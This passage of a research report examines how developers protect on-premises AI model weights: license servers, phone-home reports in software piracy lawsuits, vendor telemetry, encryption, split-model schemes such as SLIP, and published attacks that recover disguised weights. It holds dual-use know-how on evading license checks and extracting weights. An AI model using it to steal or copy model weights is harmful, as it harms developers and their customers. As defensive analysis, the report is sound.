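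Bitmanagement appealed again, now asking for $85,913,400, and lost in January 2025. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit acknowledged that the logs were missing a year and covered only use with SPIDERS 3D, but it accepted the trial court's way of filling the gaps. Witnesses had known of no other demand for the program, and Bitmanagement had offered no usage figures of its own. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement Damages to Copies of Software* (2025) notes that the company could hardly have produced such figures, because it couldn't see the Navy's use, and advises other vendors to charge by the copy and negotiate audit or reporting rights.

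The Navy seems to have used very few of the enormous number of copies it made. In the two years the logs cover, SPIDERS 3D never had more than 36 uses in a day, so a working license server with a limit of 38 might not have turned anyone away.

A similar dispute arose over TETRA, a program for linking military health records. According to Midpage's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2022), the government licensed 64 processor cores and 50 user seats. The vendor, 4DD, relied on a license portal instead of the program's own reporting feature, which was turned off. The government installed far more than it had licensed and paid $1.7 million in 2015 for 168 extra cores. 4DD was awarded about $12.7 million in further litigation, but the appeals court vacated part of that award in July 2026, as IP Update reported in *Book of wisdom has limits* (2026).

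### Copying, running and publishing under a license server

A license server does not record when someone copies the weights. A backup program can read the file, or an employee can drag the folder to a portable drive, without opening a session. Even the Navy's mass installation would not have appeared in the records of a working server, because an installed copy contacts the server only when someone starts it.

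Whether a server registers a private run depends on what software the copier starts. A careless employee who takes the whole package home and launches it as usual will probably get an error, because the license server is out of reach. If the package uses online renewal, it may also contact the developer's server. Someone who loads the weights with vLLM contacts neither server. The plug-in similarly did useful work without requesting a session from Flexera. The session log looks normal in both cases, so it should barely change the developer's suspicion.

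Publishing the model leaves no entry in the log either. The license file often names the customer, so an uploader who posted the entire installation folder could reveal where the copy came from, but an uploader who thought of this would delete the file first.

License servers are much better at helping a customer who wants to stay within its license limits. A large organization often doesn't know how many of its staff have a program open. The server refuses any request that would exceed the limit, and its record of use and refusals shows how many more licenses to buy. The Navy wanted Flexera for this purpose and told Bitmanagement that the usage records would help it justify further purchases.

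A developer of a packaged model could use a license server in the same way, but it would be better to count GPUs, running installations or simultaneous requests than the number of times someone starts the model server. One running model server can answer thousands of people, so the number of starts is a poor measure of use. A limit on installations would stop an administrator who set up a second office without checking the contract, and an administrator who wanted to exceed the limit would have to disable the check on purpose. Before the rollout, the developer should also test that every component able to answer a request first gets permission from the license server, because Bitmanagement bore most of the cost of the mistake even though the appeals court put that duty on the Navy.

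## Phone-home reports and usage telemetry

A license server keeps its records on the customer's network, so Bitmanagement had to rely on the Navy for usage figures. Software can also report directly to the vendor over the internet. Some programs do this only when they detect tampering or a counterfeit license, and vendors have based piracy lawsuits on these phone-home reports. Other programs routinely send usage telemetry, which records how much work a licensed installation does.

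### What triggers a phone-home report

The best public record comes from electronic design automation, the expensive software that engineers use to design chips and circuit boards. Cadence and Synopsys, two large American vendors, control access to their software with license servers much like the one the Navy was supposed to use. A pirate who can't forge the vendor's signature on a license can patch the software to accept a counterfeit license, and file-sharing sites offer such "cracked" copies.

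A crack only has to make the program run, so code that reports to the vendor can remain in the cracked copy. The program works just as well with that code, and the pirate may not know it is there.

Synopsys (2021) described its reporting system in a motion against the University of Rhode Island. The license server can flag a key as possibly counterfeit if entries in the license file are missing or incorrect. Security code inside the program sends Synopsys a report whenever it detects potential unauthorized use, and Synopsys then investigates whether someone is evading the license check. The keys at the university allegedly gave unlimited licenses for virtually every Synopsys tool, presumably more than any real customer buys.

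If a program detects a counterfeit key but keeps running and sends reports, the vendor collects evidence of who is using it and how often. If the program refused to start instead, the pirate would know that the crack was incomplete and could fix it.

### What the reports contain

The reports identify computers and accounts. In *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler (2018) wrote that, according to Synopsys, its software transmits the MAC address, a number that identifies a network card; the IP address, which locates the machine on the internet; and the server's host name, which an administrator chooses. Reports in other cases also contained usernames and email addresses.

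The vendor has to work out from these details which organization is responsible. Internet registries publish who holds each block of IP addresses, and Synopsys traced two addresses in the Rhode Island reports to the university's telecommunications department. The reports also contained two usernames, two workstations named after them, and an email address at the university. Anyone can pick a misleading username, and an IP address may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of clients, but all of these clues together are hard to explain innocently.

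The vendor may still be wrong about who used the software. Ubiquiti, a networking equipment maker, kept Synopsys software on servers in Taiwan, and its employees logged in from their own computers. The reports identified the server and the account on it, not the employee's machine. Synopsys alleged about 39,000 unauthorized uses, but only 626 came from IP addresses in the United States, so Ubiquiti argued that nearly all the activity took place abroad. Synopsys answered that an American employee who logged in to a server in Taiwan would appear in the data as a Taiwanese user, and nobody disputed that at least one employee had sometimes worked this way. Most people also use AI models through a server, so a report from a model package would have the same weakness.

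Responsibility can be unclear even when the vendor has identified the right company. Synopsys alleged that it had detected more than 15,000 uses of counterfeit keys by people associated with AzurEngine, which had no current license. Judge Larry Alan Burns noted AzurEngine's defense that it believed it had permission because its Chinese business partner had claimed to provide valid access.

### Cadence v. Yunjing

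The largest count of unauthorized uses in these lawsuits concerns Yunjing, a group of Chinese companies that makes robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal. Cadence alleges that the companies used cracked copies of its software with counterfeit license files. In *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Cadence produced phone-home data showing more than 200,000 unauthorized uses between January 2022 and July 2025. The data included at least 80 usernames linked to narwal.com email accounts.

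That averages about 4,700 uses a month. The last ones came after Yunjing asked the court in April 2025 to dismiss the case. Cadence says it had been sending letters about its findings since at least 2024 and had requested an audit, which its license agreement allows. It alleges that Yunjing did not comply and kept using the software. If the first letter went out in 2024, Cadence had by then collected two years or more of reports, so a vendor that detects unlicensed use quickly may still be slow to respond.

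Yunjing's lawyer said that company policy forbids unlicensed software. But in answer to Cadence's questions, the companies said the Cadence software used on their computers came from a third-party website. They added that the site's installer ran automatically, without giving anyone a chance to accept the license terms, and that people could install and use the software offline.

Offline use came up as part of a legal argument, but it also means the true number of uses may be well above 200,000, because a computer that never connected to the internet could not have sent a report. For the same reason, the case provides no estimate of how many other companies use cracked copies behind a firewall that blocks the reports.

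On March 17, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to dismiss the lawsuit. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims are strong enough to proceed, so she did not find that Yunjing had done what Cadence alleges. She gave the phone-home data some weight. She considered the 80 accounts, together with Narwal's job advertisements for engineers skilled in Cadence's software, sufficient initial evidence that the company had accepted its employees' use of the software. She also let Cadence rely on the American law against circumventing copy protection, a result that TLBlog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* considers correct but sweeping.

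### What the Synopsys counts measure

Sunlune, a chip design company in California, bought a limited license to three Synopsys products in August 2023. Synopsys alleged that Sunlune then used counterfeit keys to run more copies than it had paid for, and to run a fourth product it had not licensed. Most of the unauthorized use took place that same month, and the judge inferred that Sunlune had planned it when it bought the license.

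The case offers a rare check on how many unauthorized uses phone-home reports miss. Synopsys's own data showed more than 11,000 such uses under seven usernames. An expert who examined copies of Sunlune's disks then found more than 15,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation*. Taken at face value, these figures mean the reports had recorded about 73% of the uses.

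That percentage could be too high or too low. The 11,000 figure comes from the complaint of January 2024, but the unauthorized use continued until April, so some of the extra uses may have happened after the complaint. But the expert also concluded that Sunlune had destroyed evidence, which would have hidden uses from the forensic count. Sunlune's machines did connect to the internet, so the 73% can't be applied to companies that kept theirs offline, which Synopsys would never have noticed.

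In November 2024 the court awarded Synopsys $27.5 million, the legal maximum of $2,500 for each of the 11,000 uses in the complaint. Sunlune tried to defend itself without a lawyer, which a corporation may not do in federal court, so the judge entered a default judgment and accepted Synopsys's allegations as true. Bitmanagement, which had no usage figures of its own, got $154,400. The two awards were made under different laws, but a vendor with its own count of unauthorized use is in a better position to claim damages.

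Only in the Sunlune case did the alleged uses lead to a judgment for damages:

| Defendant | Unauthorized uses, according to the vendor | Status of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ubiquiti | About 39,000 | Alleged; the case ended in 2019 with an agreed judgment |
| AzurEngine | More than 15,000 | Alleged in a request for a court order |
| University of Rhode Island | More than 135,000 | Alleged in a request for a court order |
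| Sunlune | More than 11,000 in the vendor's data | Accepted as true in a default judgment |
| Yunjing | More than 200,000 | Alleged; the court refused to dismiss the case |

A "use" in these cases means only that the program was started once. The Rhode Island reports began around November 2020 and had passed 135,000 by late January 2021, with at least two user accounts involved. That is roughly 1,500 uses a day, too many for two people to start by hand, so scripts were probably starting the program repeatedly to run simulations. The totals are good evidence of persistent use, but they don't show how many people or copies were involved.

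### Why copied weights send no reports

In all these cases, the reporting code was inside the program people wanted to use. Each pirated copy therefore put the vendor's code on the pirate's machine, where it ran whenever the pirate used the program.

Weights cannot send reports or check licenses. Any reporting code is in the developer's serving software, which does not run when someone loads the weights with vLLM instead. The developer can sue a thief it has identified, as Cadence and Synopsys did, but the stolen weights won't help it identify the thief.

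A developer could in principle hide a reporting routine in a weights file that uses Python's pickle, an older format that can include instructions that run when someone loads the file. But security scanners look for such instructions, and a thief can remove them by converting the file to a numbers-only format or quantizing it. A developer might also train a model to request a particular web address when it has web tools, but whoever runs the copy decides which tools it gets and can watch or block its traffic.

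By default, the serving software vLLM sends anonymous statistics, such as the type of GPU and the model's general design, to its own maintainers, not to the model's developer. A thief can turn this off with one setting.

Phone-home code could still catch a careless employee who took the whole package home and started it on a computer with an internet connection. If that employee posted the whole package online, the developer might receive reports from computers all over the world as people tried to run it unmodified. A developer that ships a package should probably include such code for these cases. The code would not help against a state intruder who moves the weights to a closed network, and copying the files would not trigger a report in any of these cases.

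If software sends a report only when something is wrong, the developer also can't tell an honest customer from a cheating one whose firewall blocks the report, because the developer receives nothing from either. Regular messages help, because the developer notices when they stop. But they come only from the licensed installation, so the developer would see no sign of a copy running elsewhere unless it changed how that installation was used.

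### What self-hosted AI products send

NVIDIA's NIM products, which package models with the software to serve them, send no telemetry unless the customer turns it on with a single setting. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Usage*, they then send anonymous metadata such as the hardware type and the NIM version, but not user data, model inputs or results.

NVIDIA's legal terms describe the data more broadly. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, quotes a clause under which the telemetry covers the service's settings, "usage data" and the hardware environment. "Usage data" could include request volume, though the technical documentation does not mention it. The archived terms give configuration and product improvement as NVIDIA's purposes, and ConductAtlas does not list piracy detection among them.

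NeMo, NVIDIA's set of tools for building and running AI applications, seems to send telemetry by default, since NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy* explains how to opt out. A customer can turn telemetry off for the whole platform or for a single command. In Guardrails, the part of NeMo that filters what a model receives and produces, an administrator has to opt out before starting the program, because otherwise a process that sends regular messages will keep running. NVIDIA also warns that opting out doesn't affect what an outside company collects when the customer sends requests to that company's model.

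When customers use NVIDIA's online service to check that a GPU is in a protected state, NVIDIA collects data about the device and telemetry from the checking software, under its terms for confidential computing. It may also collect IP addresses. A model developer could learn from such a service which machines contacted it for approval, but not what anyone did with a copy of the model on a machine that never contacted it.

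GitLab's goal for its self-hosted AI features was to let customers keep all requests, responses and logs inside their own network (Carroll and Bonet, 2024, *Self-Hosted Model Deployment*). It also planned a local search index of its documentation for air-gapped sites, because the normal search relies on a Google service. Since GitLab doesn't charge offline customers by usage, it has little need for their usage figures.

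Ordinary server software can be more demanding. F5's *Configure telemetry and web analytics* says that NGINX Instance Manager, F5's tool for managing web servers, starts transmitting as soon as the customer applies a valid license and sends daily usage data so that F5 can compare use with what the customer bought. Customers can turn telemetry off, and those who leave it on have to open their firewall to F5's addresses. F5's *Change telemetry settings* describes separate settings for connected and disconnected sites.

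AI vendors have published much less about what air-gapped customers should send, which in many cases may be nothing. A developer could ask the customer to export a usage file every month and carry it to a connected computer, much as with offline activation. The file would be harder to edit if each entry contained a hash of the one before it, because deleting an entry would then break the chain. An administrator could still restore an older snapshot and generate a new record of the month that shows less use. The file would also record only what the licensed software did.

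### Inferring a copy from falling usage

A developer that receives usage figures might try to detect an unlicensed copy indirectly. If a customer secretly moves part of its work to such a copy, the licensed installation should process fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Suppose an installation normally processes $\mu$ = 100 million tokens a week, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ = 15 million, which means that a typical week is about 15 million above or below the average. The customer then diverts a fraction $d$ = 10% of its work to a copy. The developer compares the average of $n$ = 26 weeks before the diversion with the average of the 26 weeks after it. The expected fall, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages), is

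$$z = \frac{d\,\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}} = \frac{10}{15\sqrt{2/26}} \approx \frac{10}{4.16} \approx 2.4$$

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall this large about once in 120 comparisons. The signal looks useful, but the developer has to wait half a year for it. A developer with 200 honest customers should also expect one or two of them to show a fall this large in each round. If it raises an alarm only at 2.4 or more, it will miss a real 10% diversion about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed fall as to enlarge it.

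Smaller diversions take much longer to detect, since halving the fraction quadruples the number of weeks needed:

| Share of work diverted | Weeks needed before and again after, for z = 2.4 |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 7 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 5% | 104 |
| 1% | 2,592 (about 50 years) |

These figures depend on generous assumptions. The formula treats each week as independent, but a busy week usually follows another busy week. If half of one week's deviation carries over into the next, $z$ for a 10% diversion drops from 2.4 to about 1.4. The formula also assumes the developer splits the data at the date the diversion began. If the diversion began halfway through the second period, the average fall would be 5 million tokens instead of 10 million, and $z$ would be 1.2. Finally, the formula assumes normal demand would have stayed level. A customer whose use was growing by 10% could divert a similar amount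 and show almost no change.

The bigger difficulty is that usage can fall for many innocent reasons. A project ends, a department shrinks, or an engineer shortens the prompts or starts storing common answers. The customer may have moved some work to a competitor's model, which is legal. Holidays and budget cycles also affect a comparison between the two halves of a year. The formula accounts for none of this. It measures only how unusual a fall would be if weekly noise were the only cause.

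For example, suppose 60% of customers who divert work show a fall of this size, but so do 20% of those who don't. A developer that thought there was a 5% chance a customer was diverting work should raise that to about 14% after seeing such a fall. These percentages are invented. If the real ones are similar, a fall in usage would justify a polite question to the customer but hardly an accusation.

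A copy that serves new demand doesn't change the licensed installation's usage figures. If a cheating customer sets up the copy in an office that never used the licensed model, the original installation stays as busy as before. The same is true if an intruder runs a stolen copy elsewhere. Even a customer who moves existing work to a copy could keep the total steady by sending meaningless prompts to the licensed installation, though this would use some computing time. Looking for a drop in usage works best against a customer who pays by the token, moves a large share of steady work to a copy, and doesn't think to disguise the drop.

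### Customers' objections and the vendors' reply

Many customers chose an on-premises model for secrecy, and reports to the vendor weaken it. Host names and network addresses help an attacker map a company's systems. Usage volumes may reveal that a bank is preparing a large deal or that a government agency is dealing with a crisis. Usernames and email addresses, and often IP addresses, count as personal data under European law, so collecting them requires a legal basis. A hospital or defense contractor may reasonably decide that blocking every outgoing connection is simpler than checking what each one contains.

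Ubiquiti and a related company raised these objections in court, filing counterclaims that described Synopsys's reporting code as spyware. Judge William Orrick (2018) summarized the counterclaims in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*. The two companies alleged that Synopsys had hidden the code in its programs, that the code had searched unrelated parts of their computers, and that Synopsys had shared the results with two outside compliance firms. They said they learned of the code only in May 2016, when one of those firms emailed Ubiquiti's chief executive to ask for money. They also accused Synopsys of waiting two and a half years to increase the fees it could demand.

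Synopsys replied that anyone who downloaded its software had to click through a notice. The notice said that the products communicate with Synopsys to detect piracy, and that Synopsys would use the information to "pursue software pirates and infringers." Ubiquiti disputed whether there was proof that anyone had clicked, and argued that clicking could not have authorized a search of unrelated files.

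In March 2018 Orrick dismissed the related company's counterclaims but allowed it to try again. He found no facts showing that the reporting had caused a real loss and saw no obvious economic value in a list of IP addresses and usernames. But he did not accept that customers who voluntarily install a program have agreed to everything inside it. Hidden code that collects more than the customer allowed could, in his view, exceed its authorization. An order by Orrick (2019) ended the case with an agreed judgment and a permanent injunction, and both sides gave up their claims. The court therefore never decided whether the reporting code was lawful. To avoid the same dispute, a developer should describe its reports plainly in the contract and keep them to a minimum.

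Synopsys defended its enforcement program in the Rhode Island case by arguing that piracy is unfair to paying customers and that the program is meant to correct this. NVIDIA says routine telemetry benefits customers because it helps find bottlenecks, catch conflicts between software versions and fix faults sooner.

NVIDIA's reply is persuasive about harm, because a report with no names, prompts or results does little. But such telemetry is almost useless against copying. An anonymous message about a GPU and a version number can't show which customer sent it, and because telemetry is off by default, a customer with something to hide can leave it off without attracting attention. To detect copies, a developer would need contractually required reports that identify the installation. One total per week would be enough for the comparison of usage over time, and the customer could read that number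 before sending it.

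## Encrypting the weights or withholding part of the model

License checks and phone-home code don't stop anyone who loads the weights into other software. A developer can try to prevent this by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to its own program. It can also keep a small, essential part of the model on a machine the customer doesn't control, so the files on the customer's disks are incomplete.

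### From encrypted file to running model

Before shipping the model, the developer encrypts the weights with a standard cipher such as AES, using a random key of typically 32 bytes. The serving program needs this key at start-up to decrypt the weights into memory. In a careful design, the program fetches the key from the developer's server after a license check. An air-gapped site has to store the key locally, perhaps in the license file. The weakest designs hide it in the program's own code.

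Nobody can realistically guess a 32-byte key, so an attacker looks for the key or the decrypted weights. The customer's machine holds one or both while the model runs. Calculating directly on encrypted numbers is far too slow for language models, so the GPU needs the decrypted weights. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can read whatever the processor reads. Decrypting one layer at a time exposes less at any moment, but most models use every layer for every token, so the whole model still passes through memory repeatedly. The developer can scatter the key through the code or make the program quit when it detects analysis tools. These tricks slow an attacker down, as hidden license checks do in engineering software, but only hardware that hides memory from the administrator removes the underlying weakness.

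Encryption still stops a good deal of copying. An employee who takes the encrypted file home can't run it or post a usable copy, and an intruder who reaches only the backups gets nothing useful. Encryption might have deterred the Miqu leaker. A cheating customer is in a much better position to copy the model because they control the machine.

A thief can also take the encrypted file and its key at different times. The file may be hundreds of gigabytes, but the key would fit in a text message. An intruder could copy the file this year and get the key next year, and the developer can't protect the stolen copy by issuing a new key.

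### Limits on hiding a secret in a program

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand its inner workings. A perfect obfuscator would let a developer ship a model that answers questions without revealing its weights. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can work perfectly on every program.

The proof uses a contrived program with two functions. The first returns a password for one particular random number and zero for any other input. The second takes a program as input, runs it on that number, and reveals a secret if the result is the password. Anyone who has the code, even scrambled, can run the program on its own code and get the secret, while someone who can only send queries will almost never guess the number.

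The theorem leaves open whether neural networks are among the programs that can't be obfuscated. It also doesn't rule out weaker guarantees. Cryptographers have since found ways to scramble programs so that, if two programs are equally long and do the same thing, nobody can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

The more immediate obstacle is the time and storage that obfuscation requires. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate for obfuscating the AND function on 32 bits, which only checks whether all 32 are ones. Preparing the program would take 23.5 minutes, storing it would take 11.6 GB, and each evaluation would take 77 seconds. A language model, by comparison, performs billions of multiplications for each token.

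Even a fast and perfect obfuscator would not prevent copying, because the scrambled program would still work if a thief copied all of it. The thief could not easily quantize or retrain the model, but many buyers of a stolen copy wouldn't need to.

### Models taken from apps and browsers

Phone apps were an early test of how developers protect models on other people's devices. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun and colleagues analyzed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American app markets. Of the apps that ran machine learning on the phone, 41% did not protect their models. Many others used weak protection, such as shipping the same encrypted model in several apps. The researchers recovered even encrypted models with what they called unsophisticated analysis. They estimated that a leaked model could be worth up to millions of dollars to an attacker.

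These figures are old and concern small models for phones, so they are weak evidence of how well a large AI developer could protect a server product today. They do show that many companies that stood to lose if their models were copied had made little effort to protect them.

Google's Gemini Nano, a small closed model that runs on users' own devices, is a more recent case. Google's Chrome browser uses it for some AI features. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Chrome by default downloads the model to desktop computers as a file of several gigabytes named weights.bin.

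Users had noticed such a file long before. On Hugging Face, wave-on-discord's page *gemini-nano* offers a 1.78 GB weights.bin for download, and the file was still there five months after the upload. Another page, titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, names a test version of the browser as the source. It points readers to an ordinary folder on their own computers and explains how to run the model with free software from Google. This suggests that the file had no effective encryption and that extracting it may have meant only copying it. Google was giving the model away to a huge number of people and may have seen little point in hiding it. The case is therefore poor evidence about how long a serious attempt at encryption would last.

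### What a delay is worth

Video games offer better evidence on serious attempts. Publishers add Denuvo, a commercial protection system, to PC games to stop people from running unpaid copies. Groups of hackers compete to remove it and often succeed, but the time they need varies a lot from game to game.

The researcher William Volckmann used this variation to estimate what the protection is worth. His study covered 86 games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). TechSpot explains that he treated the timing of the cracks as random, which let him compare games cracked early with games that stayed protected. A crack in the release week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, a crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing.

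These figures fit a loss that halves every three weeks. If $t$ is the number of weeks before the crack, the share of revenue lost is roughly

$$L(t) = 20\% \times 2^{-t/3}$$

which gives 20% at release, 5% at six weeks and a little over 1% at twelve. The study's abstract, which The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* quotes, puts the average benefit of Denuvo at 15% of total revenue. As heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports, Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks and lose very little.

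A closed model also loses value as newer models overtake it. If encryption holds for six months and the developer releases a better model after five, a customer who extracts the old weights gains much less than it hoped. This reasoning doesn't apply to a state that wants the model's abilities for its own purposes, because the model keeps those abilities after a better one comes out.

The games in the study all came out before AI agents could do much reverse engineering. Agents seem well suited to removing copy protection, since they can run the altered program after each attempt and see whether the protection is gone. If they cut a twelve-week job to three weeks, the publisher's loss under the formula above would rise from about 1% to 10%. Developers can use agents too, for instance to redesign the protection for every release, so the net effect is hard to predict. But a developer that relies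 on protection to delay attackers should base its estimate of the delay on attackers with current tools, not on Denuvo's record up to 2022.

Volckmann could date each crack because the hackers published their work. If a customer extracted the weights and kept them private, the developer would not know when its protection had been broken.

### SLIP: keeping the most important part back

A customer's administrators can't read the whole model from memory if the customer never receives all of it. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), written by Microsoft researchers and one independent researcher, proposes a way to withhold part of the model while keeping most of the computation on the customer's machine.

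A layer of a language model mostly multiplies a list of numbers, its input $a$, by a matrix of weights $W$. SLIP splits the matrix with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones, ordered from the most to the least influential:

$$W = \sum_{j} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

Each term consists of a column of numbers $u_j$, a row $v_j^{\top}$ and a size $\sigma_j$. In important layers of the models the researchers examined, the sizes fall steeply. The trusted machine keeps the first $k$ terms, which form a matrix $W_T$. The customer's machine gets the rest, $W_E = W - W_T$, and all of the less important layers.

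The trusted machine does only a small share of the multiplication. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns takes $mn$ multiplications, but the first $k$ terms take only about $k(m+n)$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $k = 10$, that is about 82,000 multiplications, or 0.5% of the full 16.8 million.

To compute a layer, the two machines could simply exchange $a$ and $W_E\,a$. But the customer would then see the exact inputs and outputs of each layer, and after enough questions it could solve a system of linear equations for the missing weights. SLIP therefore hides the inputs with random masks. All arithmetic is on whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, meaning that only the remainder after division by $p$ counts:

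1. In advance, the trusted machine picks a random mask $r$ and computes $c = W_E\,r$.
2. When a question arrives, it sends the customer's machine $a + r$.
3. The customer's machine returns $W_E(a + r)$.
4. The trusted machine subtracts $c$, which leaves $W_E\,a$. It adds its own $W_T\,a$ and applies the layer's remaining operations to get the next layer's input.

Suppose $p = 101$ and the values are single numbers, with $W_E = 3$, $a = 5$ and $r = 60$. The customer's machine receives $5 + 60 = 65$ and returns $3 \times 65 = 195$, which is 94 modulo 101. The trusted machine has stored $3 \times 60 = 180$, which is 79 modulo 101, and subtracts it to get $94 - 79 = 15$, the correct product. The customer can't learn anything about $a$ from the 65, because $r$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100.

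A customer could also return wrong answers to try to learn something from what follows, so Jain and colleagues added a check. The trusted machine prepares secret random combinations of the rows of $W_E$ and tests whether each reply is consistent with them. With $s$ combinations per layer and $L$ layers, the probability that a wrong result passes is at most $L/p^s$. For 32 layers, two combinations per layer and a prime $p$ near two billion, this probability is less than one in $10^{17}$.

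### How much SLIP's proof covers

Jain and colleagues proved that the customer can learn nothing about the missing weights from the masked messages beyond what it could learn from the model's questions and answers. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about hard mathematical problems, but it does assume that the split is "safe", meaning that having $W_E$ makes it no easier to build a good imitation of the model than asking the model questions would. Refael and colleagues present this assumption as a hypothesis about language models and support it with experiments.

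In one experiment, researchers removed terms from three models, the largest of which was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten terms in a single block of the model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from around 10 to several thousand. The researchers then tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by training it ten times over on a public dataset. This did not repair the versions that left 92% to 97.5% of the computation to the customer.

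The experiment is reasonable evidence that the method works against a casual thief. But a well-funded laboratory could train for much longer on far more data, and the experiment doesn't show how much cheaper that would be than training a new model.

Security also depends on which layers the developer splits. Refael and colleagues showed that withholding only one term per matrix is unsafe, because the customer can calculate that term from a few queries. Their procedure for a whole model also sends the customer's machine the unmasked result whenever the next layer isn't split. If a split layer sat between two unsplit ones, the customer would see both its true input and its true output, and could set up the linear equations that the masks were meant to prevent. Splitting long runs of consecutive layers should make this much harder.

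The reported overhead comes from a simulation of a simplified Llama 2, with a third of its layers split between a customer's device and a cloud server. Computation took 150 milliseconds on the device and less than one on the server, and data transfer took 71, so splitting the model added almost half to the device's computing time. The server performed 1.5% of the operations. This figure seems to exclude preparing the masks, which Refael and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. Each new mask requires a multiplication by the full $W_E$, so the trusted side still does most of the computation for the split layers, but in advance.

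For the customers most interested in on-premises models, privacy may be a bigger problem than speed. The masks protect the developer's weights but not the customer's data. The trusted machine receives the customer's question and has access to the unmasked numbers inside the split layers. If that machine belongs to the developer and is in a data center elsewhere, a bank that bought an on-premises model to keep its data in the building loses the main benefit. Refael and colleagues leave the privacy of prompts to future work.

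### Disguised weights on the customer's GPU

The trusted part can instead run on the customer's machine in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the administrator can't read. On older or smaller devices, this area has little memory and no GPU. In tests reported in *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025), running a whole language model there took 112 times as long. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to do the heavy multiplication on the ordinary GPU.

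Some early designs put only a few layers in the protected area. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) reports how well attackers could rebuild image classifiers from what these designs exposed. In one test, a copy built without any of the weights classified 24% of images correctly, compared with 84% for a copy built from unprotected weights. When models used one of five published defenses, the attackers' copies classified between 64% and 84% of images correctly.

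Other designs disguise the weights before giving them to the GPU, and the protected area corrects the results. The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication, so designers have mostly used simple disguises, such as shuffling the columns of a matrix or multiplying each column by a secret number.

*Game of Arrows* (2025), by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes an attack on these disguises. Each column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling changes the order of the arrows and multiplication changes their lengths, but each arrow stays on the same line. Many companies make their models by training a public model further, which barely turns the arrows. An attacker can therefore compare each disguised column with those of the public model and pick the closest. On average, the correct match was 78 times closer than the runner-up. The attacker then restores the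 lengths by training on less than 1% of the original data.

The researchers tested this attack against five disguises, on four models and seven datasets. On average, the stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without access to the weights, compared with 1.70 times for models with the unprotected weights. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, for example, a copy taken from disguised weights scored 91.7%, the original model 91.9%, and a copy made without access to the weights 55.3%.

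Wang and colleagues also proposed a better disguise, ArrowCloak. It turns each column $w_i$ by adding a multiple of a secret arrow $v$:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i\, w_i + q_i\, v$$

The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ are also secret, and the columns are then shuffled. This cut the accuracy their own attack achieved from 1.67 to 1.10 times that of a copy made without the weights. They argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as learning with errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on.

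The defense lasted about a year, until *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., August 2026) broke it. The paper pointed out that the hardness argument ran in the wrong direction. The argument rewrote ArrowCloak to look like the hard problem, but a proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem. The attack works because every column contains a multiple of the same arrow $v$. Singular value decomposition, the technique behind SLIP, finds this shared pattern when applied to all the columns together, and the attacker can then remove it. In six tests, the attack recovered at least 99.92% of the shuffled positions, and the rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals in 94% to 99.5% of cases. It needed no queries to the model and no training data.

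Adding more secret vectors improves protection but requires more computation. With 512 of them, the rebuilt film-review model agreed with the original only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Correcting for $r$ vectors in a square matrix with $n$ columns takes about $2rn$ multiplications per input, while the layer itself takes $n^2$. For that model's 768-column matrices, correcting for 512 vectors would make the protected area do a third more work than running the layers itself without the GPU.

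Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, published a more general attack in September. They showed that seven published disguises are all special cases of one formula with four ingredients: shuffling, rescaling, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a simple pattern like ArrowCloak's. Their attack, Collapse, defeats the combination of all four. It compares several disguised versions of the same weights, and a defender who regularly changes the secret numbers for safety supplies exactly those. These are averages over ten combinations of model and task:

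| What the attacker had, besides a public model and a little data | Accuracy of the stolen model |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Weights disguised by LoRO | 90.6% |
| Weights disguised with all four ingredients | 90.0% |
| Unprotected weights | 91.1% |

Zhou and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes rows and columns. Against it, Collapse did no better than an attacker who had no weights. But they tested it only against unmodified Collapse and don't claim that it would survive an attack designed for it. ArrowCloak had passed the same kind of test in 2025.

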